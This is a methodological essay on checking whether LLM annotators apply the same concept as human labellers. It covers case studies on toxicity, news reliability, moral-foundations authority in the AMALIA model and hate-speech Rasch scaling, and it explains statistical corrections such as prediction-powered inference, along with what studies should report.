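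A simpler version would work with any LLM annotator. The researcher first asks people how much they expect the labels "toxic", "rude" and "critical" to overlap, then has the model decide in separate prompts whether each label applies to the same messages. If people expected little overlap but the model marks nearly every critical message as toxic, its concept of toxicity may include criticism, or it may be mistaking criticism for insults. In either case, the researcher can read the messages that received both labels before labelling the full dataset.

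## Checking whether high agreement hides different concepts

An LLM annotator can match human labels closely and still apply a different concept if it relies on a correlate, a feature that usually appears with the concept. For example, swearing is a correlate of toxicity, so a model that only looks for swear words will label many toxic messages correctly. Its agreement score won't show that it is detecting swearing instead of toxicity.

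### Two rules that agree on 90% of messages

Suppose a game company defines a toxic message as one that insults another player. Crowd workers apply this rule perfectly, while the model labels every message that contains a swear word as toxic. The company compares the two sets of labels on 200 messages from public matches. It then uses the model to label 200 messages from a channel for established teams, whose members swear constantly about the game but usually insult each other without swearing, as in "maybe try another hobby".

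| | Public matches | Team channel |
|---|---|---|
| Insult with a swear word | 50 | 10 |
| Insult without a swear word | 10 | 30 |
| Swear word but no insult | 10 | 70 |
| Neither | 130 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | −0.14 |
| Share the crowd's rule marks | 30% | 20% |
| Share the model's rule marks | 30% | 40% |

The model looks like a good substitute for the crowd on the public matches. But if the company used the model to compare the two places, it would conclude that the team channel is more toxic, when the channel is less toxic by the company's own definition.

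Labelling more messages from public matches would only make the 90% estimate more precise. The useful messages are the 20 that contain swearing or an insult but not both. A random sample of 50 would contain only about five such messages, so it is better to collect them deliberately. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a well-known experiment of this kind, in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When one sentence does follow from another, the two often share most of their words, so the researchers wrote test pairs for which relying on shared words would give the wrong answer. The models got less than 10% of these right, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

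To write such a test, the researcher has to guess which correlate the model uses. The checks below can reveal a problem without that guess.

### Rating news sites without reading them

An easy first step is to remove the text that should determine the label and see how much agreement is left. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate sites on criteria such as corrections and ownership. The models labelled 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's unreliable sites as unreliable, but two of them also gave that label to about a third of its reliable sites.

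The researchers then gave the models only each site's web address. F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. Most of the agreement therefore didn't depend on the homepage's content, and probably came from what the models had learned about the outlets in training. Reputation is a decent guide to well-known outlets, but it won't help with a new site or one that has just changed owners. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suspect that right-wing language is associated with misinformation in the training data, in which case the models would be using such language, like reputation, as a proxy for reliability.

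In a second experiment, 50 Italian adults without special training and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria, ranked them and then rated Italian news sites. Both groups nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents regularly put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Among the 27 sites that both groups rated, the agents rejected 77% of those that people considered reliable.

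The people's ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's, so the agents may have had the better criteria. Professional fact-checkers also look at who owns a site. The experiment was small and used a single model. It recorded which criteria the agents ranked highly, but those may not be the ones that determined their ratings. Loru and colleagues suggest that people reason about content while models rely on word associations, but a ranking of criteria can't establish that.

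### Splitting the concept into parts

Pita proposes a more thorough check, called grain calibration, for concepts that come from a theory. "Grain" means how finely the researcher divides the concept. Moral foundations theory, for example, divides moral concerns into a few basic kinds, including care, loyalty and authority. A text expresses care if it refers to suffering or vulnerability, the welfare of a living being is at stake, and the writer takes a stance on it. A medical report on an injury uses the vocabulary of harm but takes no stance. A model that relies on vocabulary would label the report as care, and a separate question about the writer's stance should expose the mistake.

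The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the texts using one prompt that contains the whole codebook, and measure agreement with human labels.
2. Split the codebook into yes-or-no questions that the model can answer from the words of the text, and require a quotation for each answer.
3. Combine the answers using an explicit rule based on the theory.
4. Compare how well the combined labels and the single-prompt labels agree with people.
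5. Revise the questions that cause trouble, make the same changes to the single prompt, and repeat.

In one version, the researcher uses regression to fit the rule in step 3 to human labels, then checks the weight of each question. If the question about stance has a weight near zero, there is a problem with the question or with the way the researcher split the concept, even if the labels agree well.

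The model should answer each question in a separate prompt, because answers given together tend to influence each other. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had LLMs score several aspects of students' essays. When a model scored every aspect in one reply, a general impression of the essay affected all the scores. Using a separate prompt for each aspect halved this effect.

### The test of AMALIA

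*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* contains no data of its own, but Pita (2026) applies the method in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*. The study tested how AMALIA, a nine-billion-parameter model that Portugal funded and released in July 2026, handles the concept of authority. It used 748 Reddit comments that people had already labelled in English. An LLM translated them into European Portuguese, and another LLM and a native speaker checked the translations.

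Authority is easy to confuse with its vocabulary. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a policy isn't enough, because the writer has to take a stance on obedience or order, or judge someone as a holder of power. Four questions determine the label:

- *D*: Does the text refer to an authority or the social order?
- *A₁*: Does it take a stance for or against obedience, deference or order?
- *A₂*: Does it judge a power-holder's conduct, fitness or legitimacy?
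- *A₃*: Does it take a position on hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

The text expresses authority if

(D ∧ (A₁ ∨ A₂)) ∨ A₃,

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Take the invented comment "The president was on TV again while that company poisons our rivers". It contains an authority figure and moral outrage, but only the answer to D is yes, so the label is no. "That man isn't fit to run a country" satisfies D and A₂, so the label is yes. Three more questions ask about neighbouring concepts such as loyalty. They help to diagnose errors but don't affect the label.

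The *recovery gap* is the F1 of the single prompt minus the F1 of the combined answers. Pita decided in advance to treat a gap below 0.05 as closed and one of 0.10 or more as open.

| Model and instructions | Texts | F1, single prompt | F1, combined answers | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | Portuguese | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
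| Llama-3.3-70B, English | Portuguese | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | Portuguese | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, English | English | 0.697 | 0.643 | 0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, English | English | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.000 |

With Portuguese instructions and a single prompt, AMALIA came within six points of much larger models. When it answered the questions one by one, its F1 fell by half. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no such gap on the same Portuguese texts, so the translation can't be the main cause. AMALIA's gap persisted on 448 texts that Pita had set aside for the final test, at 0.358 (95% confidence interval 0.287 to 0.434).

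Pita concludes that only about half of AMALIA's performance can be credited to the theory and that the rest probably comes from correlates. Some of AMALIA's mistakes support this. In the final test, it found authority in 46 texts where the human annotators had unanimously found none. Claude Fable 5 read these texts once with instructions to be charitable and once to be sceptical, and a third reading settled disagreements. Claude attributed 36 of the mistakes to surface features, including 14 to general moral outrage and 10 to the mere presence of an authority figure. However, the first two readings agreed only 63% of the time, and the mistakes don't show how AMALIA reached its correct labels.

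The gap is harder to interpret because AMALIA evidently did badly on the separate questions. It answered yes to question D for only 18% of the texts in the final test, although any mention of rulers, police, parents, God or the law should count as a yes, and people had found authority in half of the full set. The rule can't produce many positive labels if the answer to D is usually no. A model might apply the right criteria when given the whole codebook and still answer narrow questions poorly.

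AMALIA's agreement with people was also less impressive than it looks. Because half of the 748 texts were positive, a model that labelled them all as authority would have an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA scored 0.711 with Portuguese instructions and 0.654 with English ones.

A small gap means only that the two overall scores are similar. The single prompt and the combined answers could both score 0.75 while being right about different texts, so researchers should also compare their labels text by text. Pita acknowledges that a closed gap shows only that the model can apply the concept part by part, not that it does so when it reads the whole codebook at once. The simplest solution is to use the combined labels in the study. For GPT-OSS-120B, this would lower F1 by less than three points, and each label would come with quotations that someone can check. A program can at least confirm that the quoted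 words appear in the text. In more than half of the texts that AMALIA got wrong, its quotations were inaccurate, missing from the text or only partly relevant.

The test cost about €30 and took ninety minutes of reading. Those figures don't include the human labels, which already existed, or the seven rounds of revision that the questions had gone through in English. The method needs a theory that specifies the parts of the concept, so it won't work for a category that researchers develop as they read. It can't show that the theory is right, or that the crowd followed it. Human annotators had disagreed about 317 of the 374 texts that count as positive here.

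### Comparing the scales of people and models

Correlations also don't measure how strict an annotator is. Sunkavalli compared 12 LLMs on 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. A uniform difference like this may only mean that one model applies the same concept of a good essay more strictly. A different concept is more likely if a model is strict on some questions and lenient on others.

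The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, can separate these two cases. It is a statistical model for ratings on several related questions, called items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people had rated about 50,000 social media comments. The ten items range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and one asks directly whether it is hate speech. The model is

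log(p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives comment *n* the answer *k* on item *i* and not the next less hateful answer, for example "strongly agree" and not "agree". It depends on four things:

- θ_n is how hateful the comment is.
- δ_i is the difficulty of the item, or how hateful a comment has to be before raters agree that the item applies.
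- α_j is the severity of the rater, which here means reluctance to choose the more hateful answer.
- τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*.

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 2, a rater has a severity of 0.5, and the item is a yes-or-no question, for which τ can be set to 0. If the item's difficulty is 1, the log-odds are 0.5 and the rater says yes about 62% of the time. If the difficulty is 2, the log-odds are −0.5 and the rater says yes about 38% of the time. Because all these values are on the same scale, researchers can compare how far apart the items are for people and for models.

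Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 of the comments. They built one scale from the models' ratings and aligned it with the human scale at the item on sentiment. The items on respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales, but those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale, so the models agreed with them only for more extreme comments. The order of the items also differed, with dehumanisation higher on the models' scale and the general hate-speech item lower. The models therefore seem to have a narrower concept of dehumanisation than people do and a broader one of hate speech.

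The usual agreement figures gave little sign that the concepts differed. The two scales ranked the comments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.916. On a set of 70 comments, the average weighted kappa between a model and the median human rating was 0.87 for violence and 0.79 for genocide.

The difference is clearer in individual comments. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people but only 22% of models rated it as dehumanising. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of each group said it called for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models said it called for genocide. The genocide item asks whether a comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people, so the models may have followed the wording more closely than people did. On the general item, the models tended to mark any comment with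 negative language near the name of a social group, which looks like a correlate of the concept.

Distances on a Rasch scale depend on how consistent the raters are, so if the nine models made fewer random errors than the crowd, their items would spread further apart even if both groups had the same concepts. But fewer random errors should also have stretched the lower part of the scale, and they can't explain why two items changed places.

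The researchers also placed the models on the human scale to compare their severity. All nine were more inclined than the median person to choose hateful answers. For the same comment and item, Llama 3.3 70B had about three times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Every model also rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. Some of the differences came from the prompt. Reversing the order of the items cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer by almost half, but the change in severity was clear for only four of the nine models.

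Most of the work in a Rasch comparison goes into the questionnaire. A project with a single yes-or-no label has no items to compare, so its researchers would have to write several, test them and collect many human ratings. The 70 comments that anchor the human scale each have more than 200 ratings. Even if the model's scale matched the human one, the concepts could still differ. A model that counted slurs and required more of them for each harsher item could perfectly reproduce the spacing between items on the human scale.

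### Relations with other variables

Both checks so far treat human labels as a reference, which is a problem if people rely on the same correlate as the model. Comparing both sets of judgments with an outside variable can reveal this. Pita describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other but only at about 0.12 with whether the pair had exchanged contact details. People and the model both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words were weakly linked to attraction in these conversations.

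The consultation study by Batzdorfer and Santagiustina used survey answers as the outside variable. The LLM's scores barely changed between runs (intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996), so correcting for unreliable scoring would hardly raise their low correlations with the survey answers. The full set of correlations also shows whether each score was at least more closely related to its own survey question than to the others.

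| LLM score | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The rights score correlated almost as strongly with survey answers on explainability as with those on rights. The score may reflect a general tendency to express concern, although both correlations are so low that comparing them reveals little.

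The same pattern can occur when agreement is high. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three LLM judges rated 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Its ratings correlated with the experts' ratings of the same quality at 0.87 on average, higher than the 0.82 between one expert and the others. But they also correlated with the experts' ratings of the *other* qualities at 0.85 on average, so the panel was mostly measuring overall quality. A researcher should check how well the experts separated the four qualities before blaming the judges, since summaries that are good in one respect are often good in the others.

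Outside variables can also show for which groups a measure works differently. In the consultation study, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put the text scores and survey answers on a common standardised scale. Business associations scored 1.00 higher in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities scored 0.70 lower. The text scores could therefore mislead someone who wants to know which groups worry most about AI, but they may be a good measure of what those groups emphasise in public.

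The researchers also tried a new prompt that included examples and asked the model to predict the survey answers. The correlations were still only 0.05 to 0.16, so the original wording wasn't the main problem. People who reported more concern about safety in the survey were more supportive of explainability. That relationship is plausible, but both measures came from the survey, so it isn't evidence for or against the LLM's scores.

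A low correlation can also arise because the text doesn't contain the information the model needs. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT models predict how baseball fans had rated a game day from 0 to 10, using only the fans' written comments. The best combination of prompt and model came within one point for 69% of about 10,000 fans, only two percentage points better than a basic prompt. The more capable models came within one point for 83% to 86% of purely positive comments, but only 42% to 44% of comments with negative details. Fans often complained about queues or parking and still gave the day a high rating. The researchers, who work for a company that sells text analysis, think part of this gap comes from a bias against negative details that a better prompt can reduce. They think no model can close the rest, because the fans didn't write down what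 had made the day good.

The consultation study has no human scores for the submissions, so it can't show whether careful readers would have predicted the survey answers better than the LLM did. Having people score even a hundred of the texts would help to answer that. If their scores correlated clearly better with the survey answers than the model's did, the model would be missing something in the text. If both sets of scores did equally badly, the survey would be a poor test of either. Finding an outside variable to compare the scores with is usually harder than getting human scores. Only 348 of the 857 consultation submissions came with survey answers, and most collections of online posts have nothing comparable.

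## Deciding whose concept counts and correcting the results

If the checks show that a model counts insults about skill as toxic and the crowd doesn't, more testing can't determine which is right. The people who run the project have to choose a standard that suits how the labels will be used. That choice also limits what statistical correction can achieve, since the usual methods adjust the model's results towards whichever labels the project treats as correct.

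### The crowd, the researcher or the expert

The crowd's ordinary usage is the natural standard when the labels stand in for people's reactions. If a game company wants to know how much of its chat players find toxic, it has to measure toxicity as the players understand it, and a model with a more careful definition would give the wrong answer. But paid workers may not resemble the players, and their labels may come from LLMs. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use LLMs for their tasks.

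A study that tests a theory needs the researcher's definition. In an example from Halterman and Keith, a political scientist suspects that large, peaceful protests make opposition seem less risky and so reduce the governing party's vote. Riots don't belong in that category, even if newspaper readers would call them protests. But a researcher who can define "protest" freely may pick the definition that gives the most convenient result, and readers may mistake a finding about a narrow category for one about protest in general. Researchers can prevent the first problem by choosing the definition before the analysis, and reduce the second by using a more specific label, such as "peaceful protest".

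Expert judgement suits concepts that require training to recognise, such as a credible threat of violence. But Halterman and Keith object to experts labelling from a definition "in their own head". They mark the resulting estimates as unbiased in one part of their appendix and biased in another. Either can be right, depending on whether the expert's concept matches the study's, which nobody else can check unless the expert writes the concept down.

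### Accepting the model's reading

Desai and colleagues give a reason not to let the model decide. When a codebook is vague, human annotators may at least share professional training or represent how ordinary people understand the term. A model's interpretation comes from an opaque mixture of training text and doesn't represent any identifiable group of people.

Hansen makes the best case for using the LLM's labels anyway. Human labels may be too unreliable to be a benchmark, so Hansen tests whether a label contains enough information to recreate the kind of text it came from. An LLM gives a passage a label, such as "negative". It then receives that label with a rough description of the passage's topic, length and style, and writes a hundred new passages to match. A program compares these with the original using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The label passes the test unless the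 original is clearly less similar to the new passages than they are to one another.

This result can be interpreted only if two other tests pass. First, when the LLM labels the passages it wrote, it must give at least 90% of them the label they were written for. Second, passages written for different labels must be distinguishable. These tests can reveal a label that the model doesn't apply coherently. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote news-style passages to be "mostly negative" on a five-point scale, but later gave only 7% of them that label.

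Hansen also tried the method on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. On sentences where the human raters agreed, the model matched their label 92% of the time, and 82% of its labels passed the test. On sentences where the raters often disagreed, it matched their label 65% of the time, and 68% of its labels passed. In the cases Hansen examined where the model and the raters disagreed, the raters had always chosen "neutral", while the model usually chose "positive". The instructions defined sentiment by the likely effect on a company's share price, and Hansen argues that many of these sentences could affect the price. The model may therefore have followed the definition more closely than the raters did.

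The method is circular, so it can miss concept divergence. A model with a different concept would make errors in labelling and writing that cancel out, a possibility Hansen judges highly unlikely. For example, if the model's concept of toxicity includes insults about skill, it will label "you are awful at this" as toxic and write similar insults when prompted for toxic messages. The label could pass every test even if the company's codebook excludes such insults. Hansen leaves it to the researcher to decide whether truth means the average human label or the model's consistency. The method also fails for some kinds of hate speech, because models may refuse to write it.

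The concept the model applies is the right standard when the study is about the model itself, as in an audit of what an automated moderator removes.

### Keeping several standards

Perspectivist approaches to annotation keep each annotator's labels and treat consistent disagreement as information about the annotators. A study might report that new players consider 22% of messages toxic and experienced players 12%, without declaring either group wrong. These approaches suit surveys of opinion and preserve minority views that a majority vote would remove.

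Keeping each group's labels separate is less helpful when someone has to act on a label. For example, a moderator must either delete a message or leave it up. This approach also requires a sample of labels from each group, and a careless annotator can be mistaken for someone with an unusual perspective.

One organisation may need different standards for different purposes. The game company could use a written definition for bans, since players need to know the rules and be able to appeal. It could use players' judgements for a report on how pleasant the chat is, and trained staff to identify threats. Each set of labels should have its own name, because people would be more likely to use the labels for the wrong purpose if they were all in a single column called "toxic".

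### Correcting a proportion

Once a project has chosen its standard, it can have people apply that standard to a sample and use the results to correct the model's. Halterman and Keith describe a version of prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. To estimate how common a label is, they calculate

θ_corrected = θ_model − Δ,

where θ_model is the share that the model marks in the full corpus. Δ is the share it marks in a random sample minus the share that people mark in the same sample.

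Suppose the model marks 30% of a corpus of chat messages as toxic. In a random sample of 500, the model marks 31% and people mark 22%. The corrected estimate is

0.30 − (0.31 − 0.22) = 0.21.

The corrected estimate is 21%, slightly below the 22% that people found in the sample, because the model marked a slightly larger share of messages as toxic in the sample than in the corpus. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many toxic messages, and the correction adjusts for this.

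The 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(σ²_f / N + σ²_d / n),

where N is the size of the corpus and n the size of the human-labelled sample. The variance of the model's labels is σ²_f, and σ²_d is the variance of the differences between the model's and people's labels. The table assumes a corpus of 50,000 messages. The model and people must disagree on at least 45 of the 500 messages for their totals to differ by nine points, but they may disagree on more.

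| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 30% | 29.6% to 30.4% |
| 500 human labels only | 22% | 18.4% to 25.6% |
| Corrected, 85 disagreements | 21% | 17.5% to 24.5% |
| Corrected, 45 disagreements | 21% | 18.5% to 23.5% |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the estimate people would reach. With 85 disagreements, the corrected estimate is hardly more precise than one based on the human labels alone, but with 45 it is about as precise as one based on 1,000 human labels. A more accurate model therefore reduces the number of human labels needed, but it doesn't change what the corrected estimate measures.

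The formula shows that the number of human labels matters most, so a fixed percentage of the corpus is a poor guide. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts typically label 5% to 10%, but 5% would be 50 texts in a corpus of 1,000 and 50,000 in a corpus of a million.

### Samples that are not simply random

If toxic messages are rare, a company may want people to check more of the messages that the model marked. Design-based supervised learning allows for this. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain the method for regressions, and for a proportion it amounts to

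θ_corrected = (1/N) × Σ [f_i + (R_i / ρ_i) × (Y_i − f_i)].

Here f_i is the model's label for message *i*, and Y_i is the human label. R_i is 1 if people labelled the message and 0 if they didn't, and ρ_i is the probability that the message was chosen for human labelling. A labelled message that had a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen counts a hundred times as much in the correction as one that was certain to be chosen. When all messages have the same chance of being chosen, the formula gives the same 21% as before.

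Both methods work whatever errors the model makes because, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes, their validity comes from how researchers drew the human-labelled sample. Every message must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for that sample. If people check only the messages that the model marked as toxic, for instance, they can't tell how many toxic messages it missed.

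The human labellers must also work without seeing the model's labels, or the correction will probably be too small. Halterman and Keith add that researchers can use a human-labelled text either to fine-tune the model or to correct its results, but not both.

Software packages for these corrections include ppi_py for Python, and dsl and ipd for R, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Saving the probability that a model assigns to each label, as well as its final choice, can help. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that this affects the precision of a corrected regression.

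A correction applies only to the model that produced the labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a test of three small models on tweets, found that their errors went in different directions, with one model systematically avoiding harmful labels. A company that switches models halfway through a year should therefore correct the results from each half separately, or it may mistake the effect of the switch for a change in its chat.

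### The correction follows the human labels

In the example, the correction moves the result from the model's concept to the concept of the people who labelled the sample. Suppose trained staff with a narrower definition marked only 12% of the same 500 messages. The corrected estimate would be

0.30 − (0.31 − 0.12) = 0.11.

Neither 21% nor 11% is an error. They answer different questions, and the statistical method can't indicate which one the company meant to ask.

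The choice matters even more when researchers use labels to estimate an effect, because the result depends on which cases are mislabeled. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows this in a simulated drug trial where the drug's true effect on harmful side effects is 1.0. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were more accurate overall, but each missed side effects in only one group of patients. The estimate was 0.37 for the annotator who missed them among patients who took the drug and 1.43 for the one who missed them among the other patients.

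Halterman and Keith simulated what happens when the human labels also follow the wrong definition. Their simulated study is about peaceful protests, each of which raises some outcome by 1, while a violent event lowers it. Annotators using the complete codebook label only peaceful protests as protests, but those using the incomplete codebook also include violent events because it doesn't mention violence.

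Each of the 250 runs had 10,000 simulated model labels and 1,000 human labels. The human labels followed the codebook perfectly, while the model's contained random errors at rates from zero to 20%. The researchers then used design-based supervised learning to correct the effect estimates. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect of 1 and varied less when the model was more accurate. With the incomplete codebook, they stayed too low even when the model made no errors.

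The size of this bias is less certain. About 14% of the simulated events are peaceful protests and 5% are violent, so violent events make up roughly a quarter of what annotators label as protests under the incomplete codebook. The paper gives the effect of violence as −5, which would pull the estimated effect of protest down to about −0.5. But the scale on the plot of the results starts at 0.6. If the effect of violence were −0.5, the estimated effect of protest would be about 0.6, so the −5 may be a misprint.

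The simulation contains no real texts and no LLM. It is more an illustration than a test, because an estimator that treats human labels as correct will reproduce any mistake in their definition. How much such a mistake matters also depends on what is being estimated. If violent events had affected the outcome exactly as peaceful ones did, including them would not have biased the estimated effect, but it would still have raised the apparent share of protests from about 14% to 19%.

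When correcting the estimates, the definition that people receive matters more than the one in the prompt. Halterman and Keith point out that the corrected estimates are biased if the model has the complete codebook and the experts have an incomplete one. If the experts have the complete codebook and the model doesn't, the model's labels are worse and the estimates less precise, but the correction still moves them towards the right concept. A team that refines its prompt should therefore make the same changes to the human codebook.

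### When the human labels are noisy

Correction can also go wrong when people share the right concept but apply it inconsistently. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies television advertisements, where two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. Researchers testing whether storytelling improves an advertisement's ratings would normally correct the LLM's labels towards human ones. But random errors in the human labels make the estimated effect too small, and correcting towards those labels reproduces the underestimate.

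The human-label estimate is the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings. If the true effect is 0.50 and the reliability is 0.64, the corrected estimate will be around 0.32. More human labels of the same quality will make that estimate more precise, but will not bring it closer to 0.50.

The paper confirms this with a simulation and examines it in 10,489 advertisements with 14,164 human annotations. Uncorrected LLM labels sometimes gave an effect closer to the reliability-adjusted estimate than human labels did, especially for features on which people disagreed most. Researchers can rarely tell from the usual validation figures when this will happen, so it isn't a reason to skip correction. LLM labels can also be badly misleading. An earlier version of the paper, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), warned that they could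 produce significant effects in the opposite direction.

The proposed remedy is an instrumental-variable estimator, which uses a second rater to remove the effect of the first rater's noise. Let x₁ and x₂ be two people's ratings of how much of a story each advertisement tells, and let y be the advertisement's score with viewers. The basic version is

β = cov(y, x₂) / cov(x₁, x₂),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If the raters' errors are unrelated, only the real differences between advertisements make x₁ and x₂ vary together. Suppose these differences have a variance of 0.64 and each rater's errors add 0.36. With a true effect of 0.50, the covariance between y and x₂ is 0.32, and the estimator gives 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.50. An ordinary regression would divide by the full variance of one person's ratings, which is 1, and get 0.32.

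This assumes that the raters' errors are independent of each other and that the second rating is related to the viewers' score only through the storytelling it is meant to measure. Both assumptions are likely to fail if the raters share a misconception. If both raters mistake a celebrity appearance for storytelling, and viewers like celebrities, the estimated effect of storytelling will include some of the celebrity's effect.

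Yes-or-no labels cause another problem because their errors are always related to the truth: a true "yes" can only be mislabeled as a "no". Suppose each rater correctly marks 90% of the advertisements that tell a story and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. The basic formula then gives the true effect divided by 0.9 − 0.1, so a true effect of 0.50 becomes about 0.63. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that other methods can sometimes solve this under additional conditions.

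The estimator also requires a second independent rating for advertisements whose viewer scores are known. At most about a third of the advertisements in this dataset can have one, because there are only 14,164 annotations for 10,489 advertisements.

### Correcting without a trusted set of labels

Egami and Shin propose a method for studies that have no labels good enough to serve as the standard. It requires at least three imperfect labellers, such as LLMs from different developers, and estimates their error rates from the pattern of their agreements. The researcher can then work backwards from the labels. If a model marks 80% of toxic messages, 10% of harmless ones and 30% of all messages, the true share is

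(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.29.

The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and for recorded features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. Testing this assumption requires at least four yes-or-no labellers, because with three there are exactly as many unknown quantities to estimate as independent facts about the pattern of labels.

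Even then, the method can't detect a concept that all the labellers share. If four models count insults about skill as toxic and otherwise make unrelated mistakes, they will pass the test, and the method will treat their shared concept as the truth. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and, where possible, including independent human labels. If the assumption is in serious doubt, they advise collecting some trusted labels after all.

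### How annotation choices change conclusions

A study's conclusion can also depend on which model and prompt the researchers choose. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

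The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about 50%. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant effect for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed an effect, GPT-4o's labels did not show it for 32% of hypotheses and reversed its direction for 4%.

Someone who searched for a convenient result would usually find one. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the hypotheses with an effect.

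High agreement between model and human labels offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. Baumann and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the risk of a wrong conclusion and how well human annotators agreed with each other.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result is significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference when there is no real one, is below 0.05. A change from 0.04 to 0.06 therefore counts as a wrong conclusion, though the evidence is almost the same. Error rates were highest near this threshold, at about 70%. The researchers also removed texts on which annotators had disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct, so a model that consistently applied a different concept would count as wrong, just like one that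 labelled carelessly. The strongest model in the study, GPT-4o, is now several generations old.

Correcting model labels reduces false positives but can hide real effects. When Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without a correction, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no effect came out as significant. Corrections greatly reduced this rate, and one method reached the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrections also increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model labels.

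Halterman and Keith still recommend combining the two, though they acknowledge that it is unclear which correction works best with small samples. In the earlier example, the model's labels added almost nothing when there were 85 disagreements in 500 messages, but they were as useful as about 500 extra human labels when there were 45. A pilot sample can show which case a project is closer to. Researchers should choose their main estimate before they see the final results, because picking the more convenient one afterwards would be another way to search for a finding.

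### What to report

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them, but Desai and colleagues found that many published studies leave out essential details. Some omitted the exact prompt, the model's version or its settings. Five of the 27 papers had at least one task for which they didn't report how well their human annotators agreed. One team checked only 50 of 68,000 posts. If a label applied to 2% of those posts, a sample of 50 would contain about one example.

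In eight tasks, researchers compared the LLM's labels with the output of an existing program, such as one that counts emotional words, instead of with people's labels. In six of these, they hadn't checked that the program worked for their purpose. Another study had an LLM label headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most central to its argument.

Desai and colleagues want journals to require a description of the whole measurement procedure, as they already do for surveys. Combined with the advice of Baumann and colleagues and the requirements of the corrections, this suggests that a study should report:

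- the definition, whose concept it represents, and why that concept suits the study
- the full prompt and the human codebook, including any differences between them
- the model's version and settings, how the researchers turned its replies into labels, and what they did with refusals
- every model and prompt they tried, with the result from each
- who labelled the texts, whether they had seen the model's labels, and how well they agreed
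- how the researchers chose the human-labelled texts, including any unequal chances of selection
- the estimates from the model alone, from people alone and after correction, with their intervals
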